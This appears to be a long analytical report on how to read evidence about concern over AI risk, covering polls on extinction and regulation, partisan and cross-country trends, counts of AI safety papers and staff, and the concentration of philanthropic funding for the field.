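Questions about policy measure what people want the government or companies to do, and the results depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In that survey, 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

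Other pollsters have found support for a halt that is in between or slightly higher. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it.

| Poll | Option to halt | Alternatives | Chose to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Oppose the proposal | 68% |
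| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September | Pause, because AI is "good enough" | Continue, because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop work on powerful systems until safety evaluations are possible | Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban more powerful systems | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

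The proposals, samples and dates differ, so wording isn't the only cause of the spread. But support is highest in polls that give people who want tougher rules no other way to say so. When Quinnipiac offered a slowdown, 47% chose it. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

Answers also depend on the tradeoff a question mentions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Sputnik reported that only 43% in the Politico poll would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take risks to stay ahead.

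About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make human control of AI a very or extremely important priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. None of this support necessarily comes from concern about extinction.

### Agreement, order and "don't know"

Some people agree with almost any statement they hear, out of politeness or haste. If a share *b* of respondents do this, and a share *t* of the rest really agree, the pollster will measure

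*b* + (1 − *b*)*t*

With *b* at 15%, a statement that 40% of people actually support would poll at 49%, but one that 84% support would poll at only 86%. Agreement bias therefore inflates measured support most for unpopular statements and very little for nearly unanimous ones.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, and between 82% and 86% agreed. Its other questions about federal oversight, which asked people to choose between two approaches or to support or oppose a proposal, produced majorities of 59% to 78%. The proposals differed, so the gap doesn't measure agreement bias. The three statements were also easy to agree with. One was that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, which sounds like common sense if no drawbacks are mentioned. Another combined two claims, that the risk of losing control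 is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A voter who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to do this can't answer accurately.

A pollster can test for agreement bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 86% agree that the most powerful AI needs an off switch and 30% agree that it doesn't, some people would agree with either statement.

Earlier questions can also affect later answers. The AI Policy Institute's questions mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and voters who had just read about these dangers may still have been thinking about them when they answered the next question. The institute says it used a neutral order, but in any order, people answer every question after the first having already read others. AP-NORC lists its questions about the country's direction and Donald Trump's performance first in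 its September results. If interviewers asked them first, some people's opinions of Trump may have influenced their answers about AI.

The lack of a "don't know" option may explain the ten-point gap between the two polls about the end of humanity. About 15% of people in the Politico poll gave no answer on the size of the risk, compared with 2% on Quinnipiac's survival question. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used live telephone interviewers in May, and if it did so again in September, people probably had to volunteer that they didn't know. The gap disappears among those who answered, since 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll (63 out of 85) and 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's (73 out of 98). This could be a coincidence because the questions differ, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from the gap.

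Leaving out a "don't know" option doesn't always raise the worried share. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's September poll, almost everyone gave an answer, yet the share who said "too fast" was nearly the same, at 64%. More people said the pace was right (27%) or too slow (8%). Opinion could have shifted with the news in the seven months between the polls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

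The best way to settle such questions is to vary the wording at random, as the AI Impacts surveys did with researchers. For the public, the closest example here is a pair of AI Policy Institute questions, which were about policy rather than risk. An identically worded ban on local data centres got 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety rules. The institute says it used split samples for several subjects, but it doesn't say whether these two questions went to separate random groups.

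A pollster could cheaply run a similar test of Quinnipiac's question by randomly assigning 2,000 people to two equal groups. One group would be asked whether they are concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and the other whether they are concerned that it "will probably end" humanity. A difference of more than about four percentage points in the share who are concerned would be unlikely to be due to chance.

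### Polls from advocates

Groups that campaign on AI have a reason to choose questions that will produce useful headlines, and they can withhold results they don't like. The Future of Life Institute's pollster finished interviewing 2,000 adults on 5 October 2025, 17 days before the institute launched its call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that Americans' knowledge of AI is "broad, but not deep". People who know little about a subject probably rely more on the wording of the question, which gives a sponsor more influence over the answer.

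The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill has a different problem. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the proposal on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Data for Progress published its poll on 9 September, and the sponsors didn't unveil the bill until two weeks later. The 68% of voters who expressed support were responding to an outline. Some of them might object to the prison terms of up to 20 years, and some opponents might like the details better than the outline, so the poll can't show that 68% of voters support the bill.

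An advocate's figures can be lower than an independent pollster's. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 86% in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards. The institute also published results showing how much public support for a ban depends on the alternative offered, which a less scrupulous campaigner would have left out.

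The institute recruited people through online panels that anyone can join, which may attract unusual respondents. In 2023 it hired YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were similar. This gives some reassurance about the respondents, but it isn't evidence that the questions were fair, because both pollsters used the same ones.

### From a headline to a finding

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) has a typical headline to practise on:

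1. Find the question and restore its words. "Fear" becomes "very or somewhat concerned".
2. Identify the type of question. This one measured concern, so it can't show that people think extinction is likely, rank it above inflation or want a ban.
3. Separate the strongest answer from the total. Here 38% were very concerned.
4. Check what else people could have said. Only 2% gave no answer, so some of the 73% may have had no settled view.
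5. Check whom the pollster interviewed, when, and who paid. Quinnipiac is a university that polled American adults during a month of alarming news about AI.
6. Look for a poll that asked about the same danger in another way. Public First found 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, while under 6% could have named AI unprompted in July.

When Quinnipiac raised the subject in late September 2026, nearly three-quarters of American adults said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and about half of those said they were very concerned.

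## Tracking public opinion over time, by party and by country

In September 2026, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI and human survival. Finding out whether concern had risen or held steady over the previous decade requires asking the same question repeatedly, which few pollsters have done. Our World in Data says long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys capture a single moment.

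### What makes a trend

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question by the same method, because rewording alone can move a result by tens of points. In January 2023, telephone interviewers for Monmouth University (2023) found 55% of Americans worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April, an online YouGov (2023) poll found 46% concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Worry probably did not fall in the ten weeks between the polls, which included the pause letter and a great deal of alarming news. YouGov's wording was starker, and people may answer an interviewer differently from a screen, so these differences could explain the nine-point gap.

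A pollster can ask the same question twice and get different results. In early April 2023, 69% of adults told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About a week later, YouGov put the same question to a third of a new sample, and 61% supported a pause. By then the open letter calling for a pause was older news, the question came at a different point in the questionnaire, and the group was small. Two polls aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

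The table gives the American polls that repeated a question about AI and human survival.

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Very | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | April 2015 | 1,005 adults, phone | 16% | 28% | 44% |
| Monmouth | January 2023 | 805 adults, phone | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| *Break: new pollster, wording and method* | | | | | |
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults, online | 19% | 27% | 46% |
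| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens, online | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults, online | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| YouGov | November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults, online | | | 36% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Online | | | 37% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens, online | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, online | 18% | 27% | 45% |

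YouGov's full series shows a fall of about ten points and then a recovery. Comparing only the first and last rows makes opinion seem unchanged over three years, while measuring from the low point that MarketingProfs reported in late 2024 gives a nine-point rise in sixteen months.

Some of the changes between polls are too small to distinguish from chance. YouGov (2026) gave a margin of error of 3.8 points for its spring poll. The margin for a change between two polls with that margin of error is 3.8 × √2, or about 5.4 points. The earlier fall is well outside that range. The six-point rise that YouGov (2025) reported between March and June 2025 is only just outside it, and the two-point rise since then could easily be chance.

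YouGov's series also has smaller breaks. After criticism of its first poll, YouGov stopped asking about the pause letter before the question on concern, and it didn't ask that question of the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible. The total share concerned stayed at 46%, so these changes probably mattered little. In 2026 the question came after a long list of other harms, such as deepfakes, and more people were unsure (18%, up from 13%). Among those with an opinion, about 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 55% three years later.

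Concern also moved in opposite directions among the youngest and oldest adults, and the two changes almost cancelled out in the total. In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. By spring 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. Both changes look too large to be due to chance.

These levels also call for some scepticism, because some people will apparently express concern about any extinction scenario. In 2023, a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes on its list. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. People who are concerned about every scenario inflate each reading, but they shouldn't distort the trend much if their numbers stay steady.

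### Before and after ChatGPT

Monmouth's 2015 poll shows that existential worry was already common seven years before ChatGPT, when only 12% of Americans had heard a lot about recent AI developments. The 11-point rise by January 2023 is larger than its margin of error, which is about 8 points if the weighting in 2015 was similar. There are no readings in between, so worry might have grown slowly over eight years or jumped in the two months after ChatGPT's release. Either way, the rise came before the open letters of 2023.

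A broader question dates back to 1987, when the research firm Cambridge Reports asked whether AI would do society more good than harm. Monmouth University repeated it in 2015 and January 2023. The share who expected more harm was 39% in 1987, 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share who expected more good fell from 20% in 1987 to 9% in 2023, as more people expected equal amounts of both.

The best-timed series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans the same question six times. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By summer 2023 it had risen to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every reading since, including June 2026. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), the share who thought AI's positives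 outweighed its negatives similarly fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023.

Americans' general unease about AI jumped in the first half of 2023 and then stopped rising. It hasn't visibly fallen as more people have used the technology, although about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). General unease also isn't a good proxy for fear of extinction. Pew's measure of unease barely moved between 2023 and 2025, while YouGov's measure of fear of extinction fell by ten points and then recovered most of the loss.

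All of these are repeated cross-sections, so they can't show who changed their mind. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel in which the same 1,241 people answered in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers on AI's effect was only 0.64, so many individuals had shifted. Some of that is real change, and some is people giving a slightly different answer to a question they hadn't thought about much. The panel had no question about extinction.

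### How liberals and conservatives moved apart

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity. In September 2026, YouGov found that concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

How much this moves the national figure depends on the size of each group:

national change = sum of (each group's share of adults × its change)

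In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) had 556 liberals, 641 moderates and 643 conservatives among 2,059 adults, after weighting. That makes liberals 27% of adults and conservatives 31%. If everyone else's views stayed the same, the national change would be

0.27 × 19 + 0.31 × (−1) ≈ 4.8 points

Concern rose by five points overall, but that figure describes almost nobody. A typical YouGov poll might miss the rise, since five points is within the margin of error for a change between two samples of 1,100. The 19-point shift among liberals is much harder to dismiss. A sample of that size includes about 300 liberals, and a change of more than about ten points in a group that small is unlikely to be chance.

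Moderates could add to the national rise or reduce it. Every ten points of change among them moves the total by about three.

Concern among liberals can also rise without anyone becoming more worried, if worried moderates start calling themselves liberals. This might account for a few points of the shift, but to explain all of it, liberals would have had to grow from about 18% of adults to 27%, and every newcomer would have had to be worried already.

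Much of the gap may be recent. In a 2023 YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the human race's existence. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race, a difference well within the margin of error. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. In late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. That question covers every kind of risk, and "liberal" and "Democrat" are different groups, so these results can't be treated as a single series. But they suggest that the sides were fairly close until at least the spring.

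The Annenberg panel is consistent with this timing. Between its two waves, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 45% to 41% among Democrats and from 38% to 36% among Republicans, so the parties were not diverging on that question. The second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

### Competing explanations

People may worry less about a powerful technology when their own party is in charge of it. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to a Pew survey described by The Next Web (2026). Pew also found that about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, while the national figure had barely changed.

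The change of president doesn't easily explain these trends. National concern about extinction was close to its lowest point in March 2025, so the change didn't immediately alarm liberals. Conservatives' concern hardly fell, although they had as much reason to feel reassured on that question as on Pew's.

Elite cues, the signals that politicians and commentators give their supporters about what to think, could explain a later split. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping a lead over other countries. Bernie Sanders was campaigning that month for a ban on superintelligence. But Trump's voters may have cared about China before he linked it to AI. The cues to conservatives were also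 mixed, since Steve Bannon had called for a ban too.

Conservatives' concern stayed flat, whereas it should have dropped if Trump's dismissals had persuaded them. The dismissals may still have prevented a rise like the one among liberals, but the trend alone can't show whether they did. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of conservatives what Trump has said before asking all of them how concerned they are.

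Voters also don't see AI as one party's issue, which should weaken any party cues. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports only a small Republican lead on which party voters trust to handle AI.

Hostility to technology companies is another possible explanation, especially as executives such as Sam Altman have appeared beside Trump. Liberals who dislike the companies might be more willing to believe that their products could kill everyone. The evidence for this is thin because hostility to the industry is growing on both sides. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to new local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. If this hostility easily led to fear of extinction, conservatives should have become more fearful too.

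Liberals use AI less regularly than conservatives. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used it regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. But using AI less is unlikely to be why liberals fear it, since in April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

News coverage could also contribute to the split between liberals and conservatives. According to *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), fears of AI wiping out humanity had been surging for a week by 15 September 2026. If liberals followed the story more closely, they would have heard more of the warnings. In the Annenberg panel's summer wave, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Even if hearing this much made people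 30 points more likely to be concerned, which is surely a generous assumption, the nine-point difference in exposure would produce a gap of under three points (0.09 × 30 = 2.7). Monmouth also found in 2023 that worry was similar among people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard little. For news to explain the split, the content of what liberals and conservatives heard would have to differ much more than the amount, and that explanation is hard to separate from elite cues.

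The partisan explanations fit the evidence best because they can account for one party's views changing while the other's stayed the same. None of this evidence can separate the effect of who holds power from the effect of what leaders say.

### Where the parties still agree

Democrats and Republicans are less divided on AI than the extinction figures alone suggest. In the autumn AP-NORC poll, as reported by Fortune, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. They differed on the tradeoffs, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

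Large majorities in both parties also worry about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy, as YouGov (2026) found early in the year.

Democrats and Republicans have been moving in the same direction on regulation. Between the Annenberg waves, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Both rises are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that Republicans are turning against regulation as Democrats demand more of it.

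Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. This is compatible with YouGov's result. The overall score averaged 16 concerns, including privacy, jobs and deepfakes, so a political split over extinction could fail to show up in it.

### Comparing countries

To compare countries fairly, one organisation needs to ask the same question in all of them at about the same time. The largest surveys of this kind cover AI's general effects, so they measure optimism and nervousness rather than fear of catastrophe.

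The World Risk Poll has the widest coverage. Gallup conducted it in 142 countries in 2019 for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and asked respondents whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next twenty years. In China, 59% said "mostly help" and 9% "mostly harm". The share expecting harm was 43% in Europe, 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, which suggests that concern about AI was not limited to rich countries.

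Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in spring 2025, though not in China. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with about a fifth in India and 16% in South Korea. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, while about half of Americans, Germans and Japanese had. Low awareness may therefore partly explain the low concern in India, but low concern in South Korea and Japan is harder to explain that way.

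These results don't show where people fear extinction most, even though Americans rank near the top for concern about AI and Chinese people near the bottom. An Italian could be more concerned than excited because of jobs, and an Indian could be excited about AI in daily life while thinking it might one day destroy humanity. Even in the United States, answers to Pew's question and YouGov's followed different trends. Comparing fear of extinction across countries would require asking something like YouGov's extinction question in each one, along with a question about how likely people think extinction is.

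Translation can make public opinion in two countries look different when it isn't. In English, "concerned" is milder than "worried", but the usual Spanish translation, *preocupado*, covers both. Survey organisations often check for errors by having a second translator turn the question back into English, but this catches a wrong word more reliably than a slightly stronger one.

Online panels cause larger errors in countries where many people aren't online. The polling company Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as China, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. In its 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. If a panel could reach only half of a country's adults, and 80% of those it reached were positive about AI, the national share could be anywhere from 40% to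 90%, depending on the views of the other half. The bottom of that range is only one point above the American figure. This problem affects the World Risk Poll less because Gallup interviewed people face to face in many poorer countries.

People in some countries also agree more readily with whatever a pollster puts to them, or avoid the ends of an answer scale. Suppose 70% of people in one country agree that AI makes them nervous and 80% agree that it excites them, while in another the figures are 55% and 45%. The first country looks more nervous on the first question alone, but subtracting excitement from nervousness gives −10 points in the first country and +10 in the second, which reverses the ranking. Pew avoids some of this problem by asking people to choose between concern and excitement, but it also offers "equally concerned and excited", which may appeal more in some cultures than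 in others.

Changes within a country are safer to compare than levels, since the translation and the way people tend to answer mostly stay the same. In Britain, after six years of tracking which dangers people see as the top threats to human survival, YouGov (2023) found that the share naming AI had suddenly risen by ten points. Because the question asks people to pick from several threats, its level can't be compared with the American one. But the rise came in the same year as the jump in Pew's American series, which suggests that ChatGPT and the warnings that followed affected opinion in both countries.

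## Counting papers, staff, money and news coverage

Counts of papers, staff and grants measure commitment in a way that polls can't, because writing a paper takes months and funding research takes money, while answering a poll takes a few seconds. But these counts have grown during an enormous boom in AI, and nearly all of them cover "AI safety", which includes much more than existential risk.

### Dividing by the growth of the whole

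A topic can attract more papers every year and still become a smaller part of its field. To see whether it is becoming more mainstream, divide its growth by the growth of the whole:

new share / old share = growth of the topic / growth of the whole

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, 1.96 times as many. A topic therefore needed 96% more papers over those two years to keep the same share of the total. If its papers rose by only 50%, its share fell by about a quarter (1.5 / 1.96 ≈ 0.76). In September 2016 arXiv received 9,869 papers, so a topic needed about four times as many papers ten years later to keep its share.

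Submissions to arXiv are still rising. On 1 October 2026 it tightened its limits on how much each author can submit, yet it received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

arXiv also covers physics and mathematics, which makes it a poor yardstick for AI safety. When AI research grows faster than physics, most AI topics gain share on arXiv, even some that AI researchers are losing interest in. AI papers alone are a better denominator. Boboris also thinks AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster. That effect cancels out of a share only if the tools speed up every topic equally.

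### The rise in safety papers

The most carefully checked series of paper counts comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that the AI safety field neglects harm to Black communities. To test this, Silva used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model selected research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, and a second pass removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic.

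| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety papers' share of conference papers grew 13-fold. In 2025 safety papers outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time in the series, by 1,282 to 1,213.

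A model from another developer repeated part of the work and matched 85% of the decisions about whether a paper's safety or ethics content was central enough to count. Errors on that scale could noticeably change the count for any one year but could hardly produce a 13-fold rise.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives similar results for three of the same conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all papers at these conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. Both projects used DeepSeek's language models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used models from different developers.

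### What "AI safety" covers

Few of these papers deal directly with catastrophe. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). Only 28 are mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That is 1.3% of the safety papers and 0.04% of all papers in the study.

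The number of papers on existential risk surely lies between 28 and 2,182. The lower count leaves out interpretability papers by researchers who fear losing control of AI, while the higher count includes research on chatbot attacks, which a company might fund simply to avoid embarrassment. An abstract often doesn't reveal the motive. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that even human judgements could contradict each other.

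A broader definition gives a very different list. In Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the first filter was a list of safety and ethics keywords, and a language model then checked the papers that matched. Silva compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that appeared in both projects. This is how the narrow definition sorted the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety:

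| Class under Silva's definition | Share |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31% |
| Safety | 27% |
| Ethics | 10% |

Only about one in four "safety" papers on the broad list counted as safety on the narrow one. Many of the others were about problems like keeping an image recogniser accurate when its input changes. Some used safety terms in a completely different sense. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage in the process.

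The broad list also missed papers. Silva's first pass flagged 3,172 papers as safety, but only about 680 of them could be matched to Roytburg and Miller's list. Part of the gap is because Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 papers from two of the biggest conferences. Much of the rest is probably due to the keywords.

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, but safety still made up about 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* points out that the Georgetown researchers deliberately included work on more than existential risk.

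A newer figure has to be estimated from two ETO pages. *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all. Safety's share would then be about 2.8%. These figures are rough, and ETO has updated its underlying data since the earlier count, so the difference from 2% isn't good evidence of a rise.

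The choice of label can reverse a trend. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counted 992 "responsible AI" papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, and describes this 29% rise as growing importance. The total number of papers at Silva's ten conferences rose by 35%. If Stanford's conferences grew at the same pace, responsible AI's share of papers fell slightly in the same year that Silva's narrow safety share more than doubled.

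Researchers can also change their labels without changing their work. Once "safety" attracts grants and readers, someone who used to write about "robustness" has a reason to put "safety" in the abstract, the part of the paper Silva's classifier used. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had links to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. By 2026, 150 of 954 did. The falling share could mean that concern about AI safety has spread to ordinary researchers, or only that the label has. A fairer test would be to remove the safety vocabulary from a sample of old and new papers and ask experts who don't know the dates which ones address a danger from advanced AI.

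### People who work on AI safety

The usual headcount comes from one person's estimates. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* cites a 2022 figure of about 400 people in technical safety and governance, and gives a 2025 figure of 1,100 (600 technical and 500 non-technical staff). These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) explains how the later estimate works. Its author listed safety organisations, estimated how many staff each had in every year since 2010, and fitted curves to the totals. The curves imply growth of 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff.

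These growth rates don't fit the two headline figures. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years takes growth of 40% a year. Working backwards from 2025 at the fitted rates gives

600 / 1.21³ + 500 / 1.30³ ≈ 570

people in 2022. Perhaps 170 of the 700 apparent newcomers were therefore already working on AI safety in 2022, and the first estimate missed them.

That correction matters because the whole field was growing too. Accepted papers at Silva's conferences rose by a factor of 2.3 between 2022 and 2025. Safety staff grew by a factor of 2.8 if they started at 400, but only 1.9 if they started at 570. So dedicated safety staff may have become a slightly smaller part of AI research even as the share of papers about safety grew rapidly. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, though, because each researcher may now write more papers.

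The headcount's largest omission is probably academics. Its author suspects that safety work has grown faster in universities than in new organisations, and the falling share of papers with links to dedicated organisations supports this. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers all fell on the safety side of their broad definition, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend heavily on whether a single paper makes someone a safety researcher.

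Safety staff at companies are hard to count because tech companies would argue that safety is built into all their work, as Semafor notes. Anthropic had about 5,600 staff on LinkedIn in the summer of 2026, and counting all of them as safety staff would multiply the headcount of 1,100 by six. Counting only people with "safety" in their job title would include staff who filter abusive content. People in the headcount most commonly work on language-model alignment, jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's restrictions) and robustness, according to a reply in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

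Having a safety team is weak evidence that a company is concerned about existential risk. A company that expects no catastrophe would still hire safety staff, because customers don't want a chatbot that anyone can trick. A team whose stated job is to prevent loss of control is better evidence, and companies could show the difference by publishing staff numbers for each team.

### Who pays for it

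Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest list of philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
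| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Eight others | $32M | $238M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, so the actual rise in one year may not be threefold. Coefficient's billion is its planned spending on catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics. Its public database showed $287 million in the two relevant funds for 2026 by the start of November. Adding three large grants that Manifund found missing from the database brings the total to about $530 million.

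The expected and recorded amounts can lead to opposite conclusions about whether Coefficient's giving is growing as a share of total AI spending. Suppose that total spending rises by 50% in a year. If Coefficient gives the full $1 billion, its giving grows by a factor of 2.4 and its share rises. If it gives only the $530 million, its giving grows by a factor of 1.3 and its share falls. The share is tiny in either case. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and if we take the total to be $500 billion, the $566 million of 2025 is about 0.1% of it.

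Few funders have published annual figures for long enough to show a trend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports $33 million for 2023, $41 million for 2024, $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026. These totals include causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the 2025 money at 86%. The fund's giving fell in 2025, when the share of conference papers on safety was rising fast.

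Coefficient supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025. Concentration can be measured by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Four equal funders would score 4. The funders on Manifund's list score 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026 on the expected figures, so the money is becoming less concentrated but still comes from very few funders.

Even this count of funders overstates the number of independent decisions. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also gave $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the rest. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a LessWrong post about the list, noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had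 not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

The totals therefore mainly show how strongly a few donors believe in the cause. The number of unconnected donors is a better sign of acceptance, and there are some new ones. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. The Packard Foundation, a large American charity with no special focus on AI, gave $450,000 over two years for international dialogues among scientists (Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). That is about a thousandth of what Coefficient gave in 2025 alone, but it is better evidence of the concern's reach than another $450,000 from Coefficient would be.

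Concentrated philanthropy also doesn't mean that a few donors have paid for the whole rise in papers. Of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and 10 credit the next most-credited philanthropic funder. About 95% of the papers don't credit Open Philanthropy.

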